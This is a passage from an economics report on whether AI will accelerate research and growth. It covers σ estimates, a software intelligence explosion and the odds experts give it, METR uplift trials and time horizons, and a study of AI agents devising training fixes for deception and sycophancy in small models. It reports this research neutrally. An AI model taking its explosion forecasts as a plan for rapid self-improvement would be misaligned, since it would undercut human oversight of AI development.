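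The OECD's method includes scientists, since it classes science as a professional service, but it counts only the time that AI saves them, as it would for accountants. If a chemist uses the saved time to find a better battery, the battery does not appear in the estimate.

Some economists have added a research effect. Cunningham describes a 2023 forecast by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI raises output by 18 per cent over ten years by making office work more productive. They also assume, rather than estimate, that faster innovation adds one percentage point a year to growth. Over 20 years this research effect raises output by 22 per cent, more than the direct effect on office work.

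Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find suggestive evidence in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", like the microscope. They expect such inventions to raise growth for a long time, while an ordinary invention raises it only until everyone has adopted it. Aghion and Bunel describe the effect on growth as permanent. The effect is permanent only if ideas do not get harder to find, or if AI keeps making research more productive.

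### Adding research to the estimate

A simple example shows how much the omission could matter. Suppose that American TFP would grow by 0.8 per cent a year without AI, its average since 1988, and that research causes all of this growth. AI then makes research F times as fast from the first day, and firms use new ideas at once. With the idea production function from the start of the report, TFP after t years is higher than it would have been by the factor

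[F − (F − 1) × e^(−β × g × t)]^(1/β)

where g is 0.8 per cent and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 3.

If AI is only as useful in research as Acemoglu assumes it is elsewhere, research becomes 0.7 per cent faster. The ten-year gain in TFP then rises from 0.70 to 0.75 per cent, so leaving research out makes little difference to the estimate.

The next table assumes more capable AI. In the column where AI is a complement, it does a quarter of the research tasks people do now, and machines become ten times as productive. Research then becomes 2.5 times as fast in Benjamin Jones's laboratory model, with σ at 0.5. In the column where AI does most research tasks, it does 90 per cent of the tasks people do now, and research becomes 14 times as fast. Both columns include Acemoglu's 0.7 per cent.

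| TFP gain after ten years | AI as complement | AI does most research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Firms use new ideas at once | 10% | 57% |
| Firms use new ideas after five years | 6% | 36% |
| Five-year delay, and research causes only half of TFP growth | 3% | 17% |

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year rises to about 1 point in the first row if AI is a complement to human researchers, and to 4.5 points if it does most of the research. In the bottom row the corresponding figures are 0.3 and 1.6 points, so even the smallest is several times Acemoglu's estimate.

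When AI does most research tasks, TFP growth rises from 0.8 to 11 per cent in the first year but falls to 3 per cent by the tenth, because ideas get harder to find and the AI in this example does not keep improving.

### The size of research and the delay before ideas are used

Hulten's theorem weights an activity by what people pay for it. Applied to research, which is only about 3 per cent of the economy, it implies that making research 2.5 times as productive would raise TFP by less than 2 per cent. This understates the effect because much of the benefit of research goes to people who did not pay for it, which is why the first row of the table is higher. A better reason to expect a small effect is the evidence, used in the bottom row, that formal research causes only half of TFP growth.

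Delays are a stronger reply, at least for a ten-year forecast. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Factories had arranged their machines around a central shaft, and gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. AI is still spreading through the economy. Baily and colleagues, citing the Census Bureau, report that about 17 per cent of American firms used it in March 2026. The figure was 88 per cent in a November 2025 McKinsey survey that included many large corporations. In a Gallup poll from late 2025, only 13 per cent of workers used AI every day.

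In the example, a five-year wait before AI can do most research has the same effect as a five-year delay in using ideas. If AI could do most research only from the fifth year, and firms needed another five years to use the results, the ten-year gain from research would be zero. Under those assumptions, Acemoglu's decision to leave research out of a ten-year forecast is reasonable. The same reasoning would not justify leaving it out of a 20-year forecast. The argument is also weaker for software, where a company can give an improvement to all its users within weeks.

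Additional ideas may also never spread. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, points out that the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth stayed weak. It draws on the Census Bureau working paper that disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. According to that study, firms get at least as many ideas per dollar as before and turn them into growth about as well, but something else has slowed the growth of all firms. EIG suggests that the causes are slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, slower growth in the labour supply, and established firms' use of political connections against competitors. If this is right, ideas are easier to find than the example assumes, but each one does less for the economy, so the two errors partly cancel out.

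### Is broad automation more important?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that economists and AI companies can overrate research. In official statistics, private research accounts for only 0.2 percentage points of annual American TFP growth, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research adds about as much. Private and public research together account for half of TFP growth but only a fifth of labour productivity growth, which also depends on investment in buildings and machines. They conclude that AI will raise output mainly by doing ordinary work, though they accept that fully automated research alone would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

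Their figures support this conclusion less clearly than they suggest. A 1 per cent rise in labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, five times the effect they estimate for a 1 per cent rise in research. But the economy spends 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour, so the same number of AI workers increases research labour by a much larger percentage than other labour. Suppose AI adds 1 per cent to the total workforce and labour is two thirds of research input. The AI workers raise output by 0.6 per cent if they are spread across the economy, and eventually by 1.5 per cent if they all work in research, or by 3.7 per cent with the higher returns to research that Bloom and colleagues' data imply.

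If there were enough AI to double the workforce, the gain would be 52 per cent from using it for ordinary work, and 28 or 84 per cent from using it for research, depending on the estimate of returns to research. A small supply of AI workers is worth most in research, though the companies that employ them may not capture the benefit. With a large supply, whether research is still the best use depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

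Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate most ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. With σ at 0.5, automating those six would make medical research at most about twice as fast, assuming each task takes equal time and laboratory equipment does not improve.

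AI research may be an exception. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies will automate AI research early because AI researchers are expensive, regulation is light and mistakes do less harm than in surgery. The reply also notes that Erdil and Barnett do not discuss AI's effect on chip technology, where measured returns to research are much higher than in the economy as a whole.

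### Where the gap comes from

Agrawal and colleagues argue that Acemoglu and Charles Jones disagree because Acemoglu studies how AI produces goods, while Jones studies how it produces ideas through research. This difference explains only part of the gap. Jones and Tonetti's simulation includes research, yet Agrawal and colleagues report that its output is only 4 per cent above trend after 20 years. Epoch AI's GATE model leaves out AI's effect on science in general and still produces growth above 20 per cent a year. Cunningham lists a model by Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to 18 per cent, because plentiful machines replace scarce workers.

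Over ten years, assumptions about how much work AI can do, and how soon, therefore matter more than whether a model includes research. They account for the whole tenfold difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. Explosive forecasts assume that AI takes over most tasks and that the extra output is invested in more AI. The modest estimates leave out this feedback and rely on data about early tools. The OECD's measure of exposure, for example, is based on the language models of 2023, with an allowance for software built on them.

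Research matters more for how soon such capable AI arrives. GATE and Davidson's takeoff model both include research on chips and software, and without it their AI systems would take longer to learn the remaining tasks. Research also matters more over several decades, when delays in adoption no longer hide its effect. For a forecast to 2035, adding research raises the modest estimates by between almost nothing and a few percentage points a year, depending mostly on whether AI can take over most research tasks in the next few years.

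## Statistical estimates of substitutability

Most of the forecasts described so far assume a value for the elasticity of substitution (σ). Economists can estimate it by observing how laboratories change their mix of inputs when relative prices change, or by comparing the research output of projects with different inputs. Nobody has yet done either for AI that replaces people across all of research. The existing estimates come from AI companies in the years before AI did much of their work, from teams of human scientists, and from factories.

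### Compute and staff at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu measured how companies changed their computing per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computing. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

The data required much guesswork. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include employees who do no research. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and, for its years as a nonprofit, OpenAI. Job advertisements, salary websites and news reports fill the gaps. The price of compute is the rental cost per operation of the chips each company probably used. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute by assuming that it was always a third of each company's training compute, which they took from Epoch AI's estimates. That ratio comes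 from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The first of two estimates of σ uses staff and research compute, measured in operations, as the inputs. It gives a σ of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. At that value, when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use six times as much compute per employee.

In the second version, the inputs are staff and near-frontier experiments, which use models nearly as large as the best existing ones and so need more chips as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu measure the number of these experiments as research compute divided by training compute. If the price of computing halves while the largest models need ten times as much of it, each experiment costs five times as much. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero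 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

In the equation that Whitfill and Wu estimate, the two versions differ by one term:

ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

The first version leaves out the last term.

The two versions reach opposite results because they price computing differently. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. The first version treats that money as buying operations, which were becoming much cheaper. Spending a larger share on something as its price falls implies that the companies were using it in place of other things. In the second version, the money bought experiments, whose price rose faster than wages, so the growing share implies that the companies couldn't easily do without them.

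Even after allowing for errors in the data, the 95 per cent ranges do not overlap. They are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second, so sampling error does not explain the gap.

### Which version is more credible

Whitfill and Wu give one argument for each version. The data are better for the first version. But if that version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed greatly. This test is only suggestive, because if both versions are wrong, the extra term could make the estimate worse.

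The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the second version most. It implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so one of the two inputs is constant throughout the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong for that reason. The second equation explains 98 per cent of the variation in the data, but part of that fit is automatic because training compute appears on both sides.

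The first version probably overstates σ because it attributes all the growth in computing per employee to falling chip prices. Over the same years, companies also learned that larger models work better.

An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. This makes the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three. An equally large error every year would not affect the estimates of σ, because the constant in the equation absorbs it, but both estimates are biased if the ratio changed over the decade.

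Forecasts depend heavily on which version is used. In Whitfill and Wu's model, with a fixed stock of chips, if σ is above 1, an explosion requires returns to research (r) above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by thinking's share of research costs must be above 1. If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as knowledge grows. But if ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

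### Teams of scientists

The value of 0.5 that Benjamin Jones uses for σ between research tasks comes from the other method, which compares inputs with results. In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones compared the citations that teams received with their members' citation records. They estimated σ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. According to Jones, σ appears to be below 1 in all of them, and the median is about 0.5.

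At that value, a team's result is the harmonic average of its members' abilities, which is close to the ability of the weakest. Suppose two scientists have ability scores of 1 and 9. Their ordinary average is 5, but their harmonic average is 1.8. Doubling the stronger scientist's score raises the team's result by 5 per cent, while doubling the weaker one's raises it by 82 per cent.

This study is the broadest direct evidence that research has bottlenecks, but Jones acknowledges that it varies the people and not the machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply, which assumes that a weak colleague holds back a project in the same way as a task that machines can't do. The comparison may also reflect how scientists form teams. If eminent scientists share their less ambitious projects with junior colleagues, mixed teams will produce less-cited work even where nobody is a bottleneck.

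Amdahl's law, from computer science, provides a theoretical reason for the same value. It gives the speed of a computer system as the weighted harmonic average of the speeds of its parts, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5. The law holds exactly when the steps follow one another and nobody can move resources between them, which is only partly true of research projects.

### Cheap calculation and slow science

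Jones also proposes a test that requires no statistics. If an important research task becomes vastly cheaper and progress does not speed up dramatically, σ must be low. Economists rely on regressions, which require inverting matrices. Jones estimates that inverting a large matrix by hand would take a lifetime, while a computer does it in a minute. Progress in economics has not sped up nearly in proportion. Hall's example of particle physics supports the same conclusion.

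How much this reveals depends on how large a part calculation played before computers. A working life of 80,000 hours has about five million minutes, so calculation became roughly five million times as fast. Suppose it made up a tenth of research input at the start and other inputs stayed the same. The CES formula then gives these speed-ups for the whole field:

| σ between calculation and other tasks | Speed-up of research |
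|---|---|
| 2 | about 50,000 times |
| 1 | 4.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.1 times |

The history of economics clearly rules out a σ of 2. That value would also have pushed computing's share of research budgets close to 100 per cent, whereas American universities spend at most about a fifth of their science and engineering budgets on equipment of all kinds. Choosing between 1 and 0.5 is much harder, because nobody measures progress in economics well enough to exclude a fivefold gain, especially if ideas became harder to find in the same period. The argument is good evidence that σ is not far above 1, but weak evidence that it is 0.5 rather than 1.

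### Estimates borrowed from factories

Forecasters who lack a good estimate of σ for AI research often borrow one from manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, quotes Epoch AI doing this. Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate of σ between experiments and insight in AI research. It cites Oberfield and Raval (2014) as an example, who put σ between capital and labour in American manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research is similar, Epoch AI argues, a software intelligence explosion would run short of compute before software became ten times as efficient.

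Forecasters borrow σ, the elasticity of substitution, from estimates for machines and workers in factories. They apply it to compute and cognitive labor in AI research, including the labor done by AI. The next table shows how much faster software would improve if cognitive labor increased while the stock of chips stayed fixed, assuming each input initially accounts for half of research costs.

| σ between thinking and compute | Thinking × 10 | Thinking × 1,000 | Thinking × 1 million | Unlimited thinking |
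|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is close to Oberfield and Raval's estimate, software would improve less than six times as fast as today, even with unlimited AI researchers. Forethought reports the same range of economic estimates that GATE draws on, 0.45 to 0.87, which implies a maximum speed-up of between about 2 and 100 times.

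These limits depend on the starting shares as well as on σ. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. With that share, the maximum speed-up falls from 5.7 to 2.8 times when σ is 0.71, and from 32 to 7.6 times when σ is 0.83.

Fixed compute can also prevent an explosion when σ is 1, even though the speed of research then has no upper limit. If compute has two thirds of the weight, a 1 per cent increase in thinking raises research effort by only a third of a per cent, so the effective returns to research are a third of r. Ho and Whitfill estimate r from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT. Each year, software efficiency roughly tripled, compute grew about 3.7-fold and staff grew about 2.3-fold. These figures give an r of about 0.96, so the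 effective returns are about 0.32 when compute is fixed. The same correction brings their higher estimates, based on counts of published papers, below 1.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought expects σ between thinking and compute to be higher in AI research than in factories, most likely between 0.83 and 1. One objection to the borrowed estimates is that they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A software intelligence explosion would raise the ratio of thinking to compute by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES function over such a range. Values of σ from 0.71 to 1 give speed-ups between 2.4 and 3.2 in the first column of the table, so they are hard to distinguish using data from small changes, but the speed-ups in the last column range from 5.7 to infinity.

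The lack of data at such ratios is as much a reason to doubt a high limit as a low one. Forethought needs further arguments to show that σ is higher than the factory estimates.

One of these arguments is that most estimates measure what happens within a year or so, when firms still use their existing production methods. Over longer periods, firms invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs, and estimates of σ tend to be higher. Charles Jones proposed this in 2003 to explain why the Cobb-Douglas function, with σ equal to 1, fits long-run growth well. Forethought adds that AI researchers who think very fast might find such methods within days or weeks.

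Continuing automation offers another explanation for the long-run record, however. In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, it can keep capital's share of income stable even when σ between tasks is below 1. AI researchers would need a comparable way to keep reducing their need for chips.

Forethought also points out that factory data cover changes in the number of workers, not large increases in how smart or fast they are. In a survey it cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. This suggests that ability matters a lot, at least within the human range, but the answers are guesses from a small sample, and they don't establish how far the gains would continue with a fixed number of chips.

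Forethought also argues from the limit that each value of σ places on the speed of software progress. It considers it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold. They could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, design better ones and optimise every part of the software. Factories offer few comparable opportunities. A limit below ten corresponds to a σ below about 0.77, so Forethought rejects those values. This method chooses σ to match an intuition about the maximum speed, and someone with a different intuition would choose another value. If compute makes up two thirds of costs, even Forethought's own lower value of 0.83 gives a limit below ten.

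AI developers may need only one good route to better AI. If large experiments are a bottleneck, developers can try to learn from small ones, improve the tools around a model or have AI generate better training data. They would choose the route that depends least on scarce chips, so the relevant σ would be the highest among the routes. This is a good reason to expect a higher σ than a study of one fixed production method would find, as long as at least one route keeps working without much compute.

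Forethought gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. It expects limited compute to slow an intelligence explosion in its later stages, but acknowledges that the slowdown could come much earlier.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Much of the dispute concerns the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Forethought argues that researchers need experiments rather than chips as such, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the bottleneck disappears from the model.

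This reasoning fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Better algorithms improve a company's largest models and its experimental models by the same factor, so they don't change the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this number can rise without more chips only if researchers get better at predicting large models' behaviour from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments as it could at full size. Whitfill and Wu hold this predictive ability constant, although AI might improve it.

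Forethought's historical evidence is that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures consistent with that fall. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the stock of chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of possible near-frontier experiments falls by between a fifth and a third every year.

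If the number of experiments fell and progress continued, σ between staff and experiments can't be as close to zero as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests. But the leading companies may have obtained a growing share of the world's chips, which could have let them run as many experiments as before.

Other evidence favours large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that better algorithms made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year but the largest models about 2.5 times. Researchers who tested ideas only on small models would have missed some of these gains. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that companies knew they would soon have more chips, so their researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. With a fixed number of chips, they might have looked for different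 algorithms, and past data cannot show what they would have found.

This question also affects models that omit compute for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, considers only when AI thinking can replace human thinking, and leaves a full account of compute to later work. If large experiments are essential, the paper overestimates the chance that the conditions for an explosion hold, which it puts at 49 per cent.

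### The call for experiments

Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical work on the existing data would add little, although Whitfill co-wrote the study of the four companies. One problem is that a company's own staff and chips do not account for all the research behind its products. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision. If academic research grew more slowly than research at the companies, estimates based on the companies alone overstate the growth of inputs and understate r.

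Ho and Whitfill propose several experiments. Laboratories could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group improves the software. They could develop algorithms on small models and test whether the gains persist in large ones. They could also measure how much progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill do not expect these experiments to settle the question, because a test at full scale needs as much computing as a leading company's largest training run, which few organisations can afford.

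*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han that combined training data and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Ho and Whitfill had suggested that such a finding could make a software explosion less likely. Patel draws a more optimistic conclusion because most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so AI might take it over. The finding makes AI a more plausible substitute for the people who prepare data, but the study does not measure σ because it did not vary the number of researchers or their compute budgets.

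Experts still disagree widely about the chance of a software-only explosion. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil named the software-only explosion as the main difference between them (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. According to Patel, they do not see this as a huge difference, and both think society needs a plan for either outcome.

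Erdil describes such an explosion as perhaps ten years of progress in six months with a fixed pool of chips. If that means software progress, it is 20 times the present pace. In the CES model, that pace is possible only if σ is above about 0.81 when thinking and compute have equal cost shares, or above 0.88 when compute accounts for two thirds of the cost. Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 is below both thresholds, and Forethought's preferred range straddles the higher one. The published estimates do not show which of the two forecasts is better.

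### Data that would identify σ

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and list better ways to measure how well research labour substitutes for compute. The best would be for an AI company to randomly vary how much research labour and compute its teams get. This would be expensive, but a company could reduce the cost by varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Their answers about doubling both would show how far duplicated work reduces the gain from a larger team.

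Doubling an input may be too small a change to reveal σ. With equal shares, twice as many researchers raise effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, by 41 per cent if it is 1 and by 46 per cent if it is 2. Few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish these cases. With ten times as many researchers, effort rises by a factor of 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3, and an experiment could detect these differences much more easily. Such large changes are practical with AI labour because a company can run ten times as many AI systems without hiring anyone.

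Benjamin Jones proposes measuring σ between research tasks by first choosing a research outcome and listing the tasks that lead to it. Experimenters would then randomly vary the resources for each task and measure the effect on the outcome. Existing benchmarks compare AI with people on individual tasks, but they usually do not vary how much of each task gets done. For a field such as drug development, the list would have to include laboratory work and clinical trials, or the result would describe only research done on a computer.

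Company accounts could also help if they separated spending on staff, compute for experiments and compute to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. OpenAI published one related figure in July 2026, reporting that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

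A rising AI share of research spending has two possible explanations, so it is weaker evidence of substitution than it looks. If σ is above 1, better AI attracts a larger share of spending even when it does the same tasks as before. If σ is below 1, AI's share should shrink as it improves at those tasks, so a rising share means that it has taken over new ones. The tasks that people keep would still limit the speed of research only in the second case. To tell the two apart, a company would have to record which tasks moved from people to AI, as well as how much it spent on each.

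## Controlled tests of AI on research work

In company data, wages, chips and algorithms all changed at once. Experimenters can instead assign access to AI at random, or give people and AI the same task. The growth models use several different quantities, and what a test measures depends on what it compares.

| Comparison | Quantity in the models |
|---|---|
| People with AI and people without it | How much AI raises people's productivity at the tasks they keep |
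| People with newer AI and people with older AI | How much research gains from better AI when the amount of human work stays the same |
| AI alone and people alone | Whether machines can take over the task, and how productive they are at it |
| Varying amounts of AI and human work on a whole project | The elasticity of substitution (σ) |

Published experiments mostly make one of the first three comparisons, so they say more about the automation share than about σ.

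### Developers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial in early 2025 for METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source software projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

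The slowdown applies to the AI of early 2025 and to people who knew their code very well. The mistaken beliefs matter more today because they give reason to distrust surveys such as the one in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain.

METR later repeated the trial with newer models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that AI now speeds developers up materially, but the method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. For example, if AI makes a developer four times as fast on half of their tasks and has no effect on the other half, a trial that includes only the other half will find no gain.

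Many developers also run AI agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a developer used to finish one task in two hours and now supervises three agents that finish three tasks in the same two hours. Each task still takes two hours from start to finish, so timing each task in a trial would show no speed-up, even though output has tripled.

Even a perfect version of this trial could not show that AI replaces developers, because a person is responsible for every task in both groups. If a job takes four hours without AI and one hour with it, AI may have done the whole job correctly while the developer spent an hour reading the result, or it may have done three quarters of the work and been unable to do the rest. The measured speed-up is fourfold in both cases, and only a test in which AI works alone can distinguish them. In the first case, the company could drop the human hour and expand the work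 by buying chips, while in the second it would need more developers.

### From one task to a whole project

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone did the same task, so participants could not hold tasks back. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

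This figure compares two AI models, so it excludes whatever Opus 4.6 already added to unaided work. It is good evidence that better AI makes an hour of human work more productive. But a person took part in all the runs behind it, so it does not measure how much the person contributed.

A whole project would speed up much less. Suppose tasks like this one take up 30 per cent of a project and nothing else changes. The project then takes 0.7 + 0.3/1.8, or 87 per cent, of its former time, so it goes 15 per cent faster. If the laboratory can spend the saved time on other tasks, the gain is 17 per cent when σ is 0.5 and 19 per cent when σ is 1. These gains are too similar to tell the two values of σ apart.

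Experimenters also tend to choose tasks that suit AI. Reducing a script's running time is a clear goal, and anyone can measure the result quickly. In a real project, someone first has to decide that a faster script is worth having, and later check that it still trains the model properly. The pilot counted only active human time, but a project also includes waiting for experiments to finish.

A test in which everyone does the same task can also miss some gains, because easier programming may lead researchers to attempt projects they would otherwise have considered too much work.

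### AI working alone

Time horizons come closer to measuring the automation share, because the AI works without a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

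The pace of this trend is better established than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time people need for each task as known, although some estimates rest on few attempts and some tasks had no successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for these problems and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into as little as 12 or as much as 62.

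Multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. This matters for *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates the same share of the remaining human work.

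A larger problem for such forecasts is that the tasks have checkable answers. Developers can train AI on problems that a computer can mark, and Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration in AI's abilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic marking is easy. METR has therefore added tasks that only people can judge. In one, AI designs a new test of AI systems and METR's researchers rate the design. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but also that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, though the second describes rapid improvement from a low level. AI also did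 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tests on ordinary office work give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because the comparison mixes different tasks and uses estimates instead of METR's direct measurements. Still, a gap that large makes it risky to use benchmark scores to estimate the share of real research that AI can automate.

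METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release. It called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance in a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. But METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was not certain.

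All of these tasks happen on a computer, so they give no direct evidence about how far AI can take over experiments with cells, animals or patients.

### AI agents against 28 researchers

The most ambitious comparison so far gave AI agents a research problem instead of a set task. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported on agents that looked for training methods to reduce unwanted behaviour in small open models. The paper covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to disguised harmful requests.

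For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, measuring how much of the gap between the untreated model and perfect behaviour the method closed. The agents could see one another's scores and code. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

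The agents improved all ten scores. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety research supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

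Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people could not see a score and try again, and they supplied only about four ideas per failure, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods. If human and AI attempts were equally good on average and varied by the same amount, the best of 150 would beat the best of four 97 per cent of the time, and would win on all seven failures about 80 per cent of the time. The agents' victory is therefore weak evidence that a typical AI idea is better than a typical human one.

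The study is much stronger evidence that AI attempts are cheap. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the chips for training, while one human idea could cost up to $1,200. In Benjamin Jones's model, a laboratory would therefore give the search for training methods to machines.

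An earlier experiment supports this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic, the agents' method closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weaker model and a strong model trained on correct answers, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Here too, the agents could score each attempt automatically.

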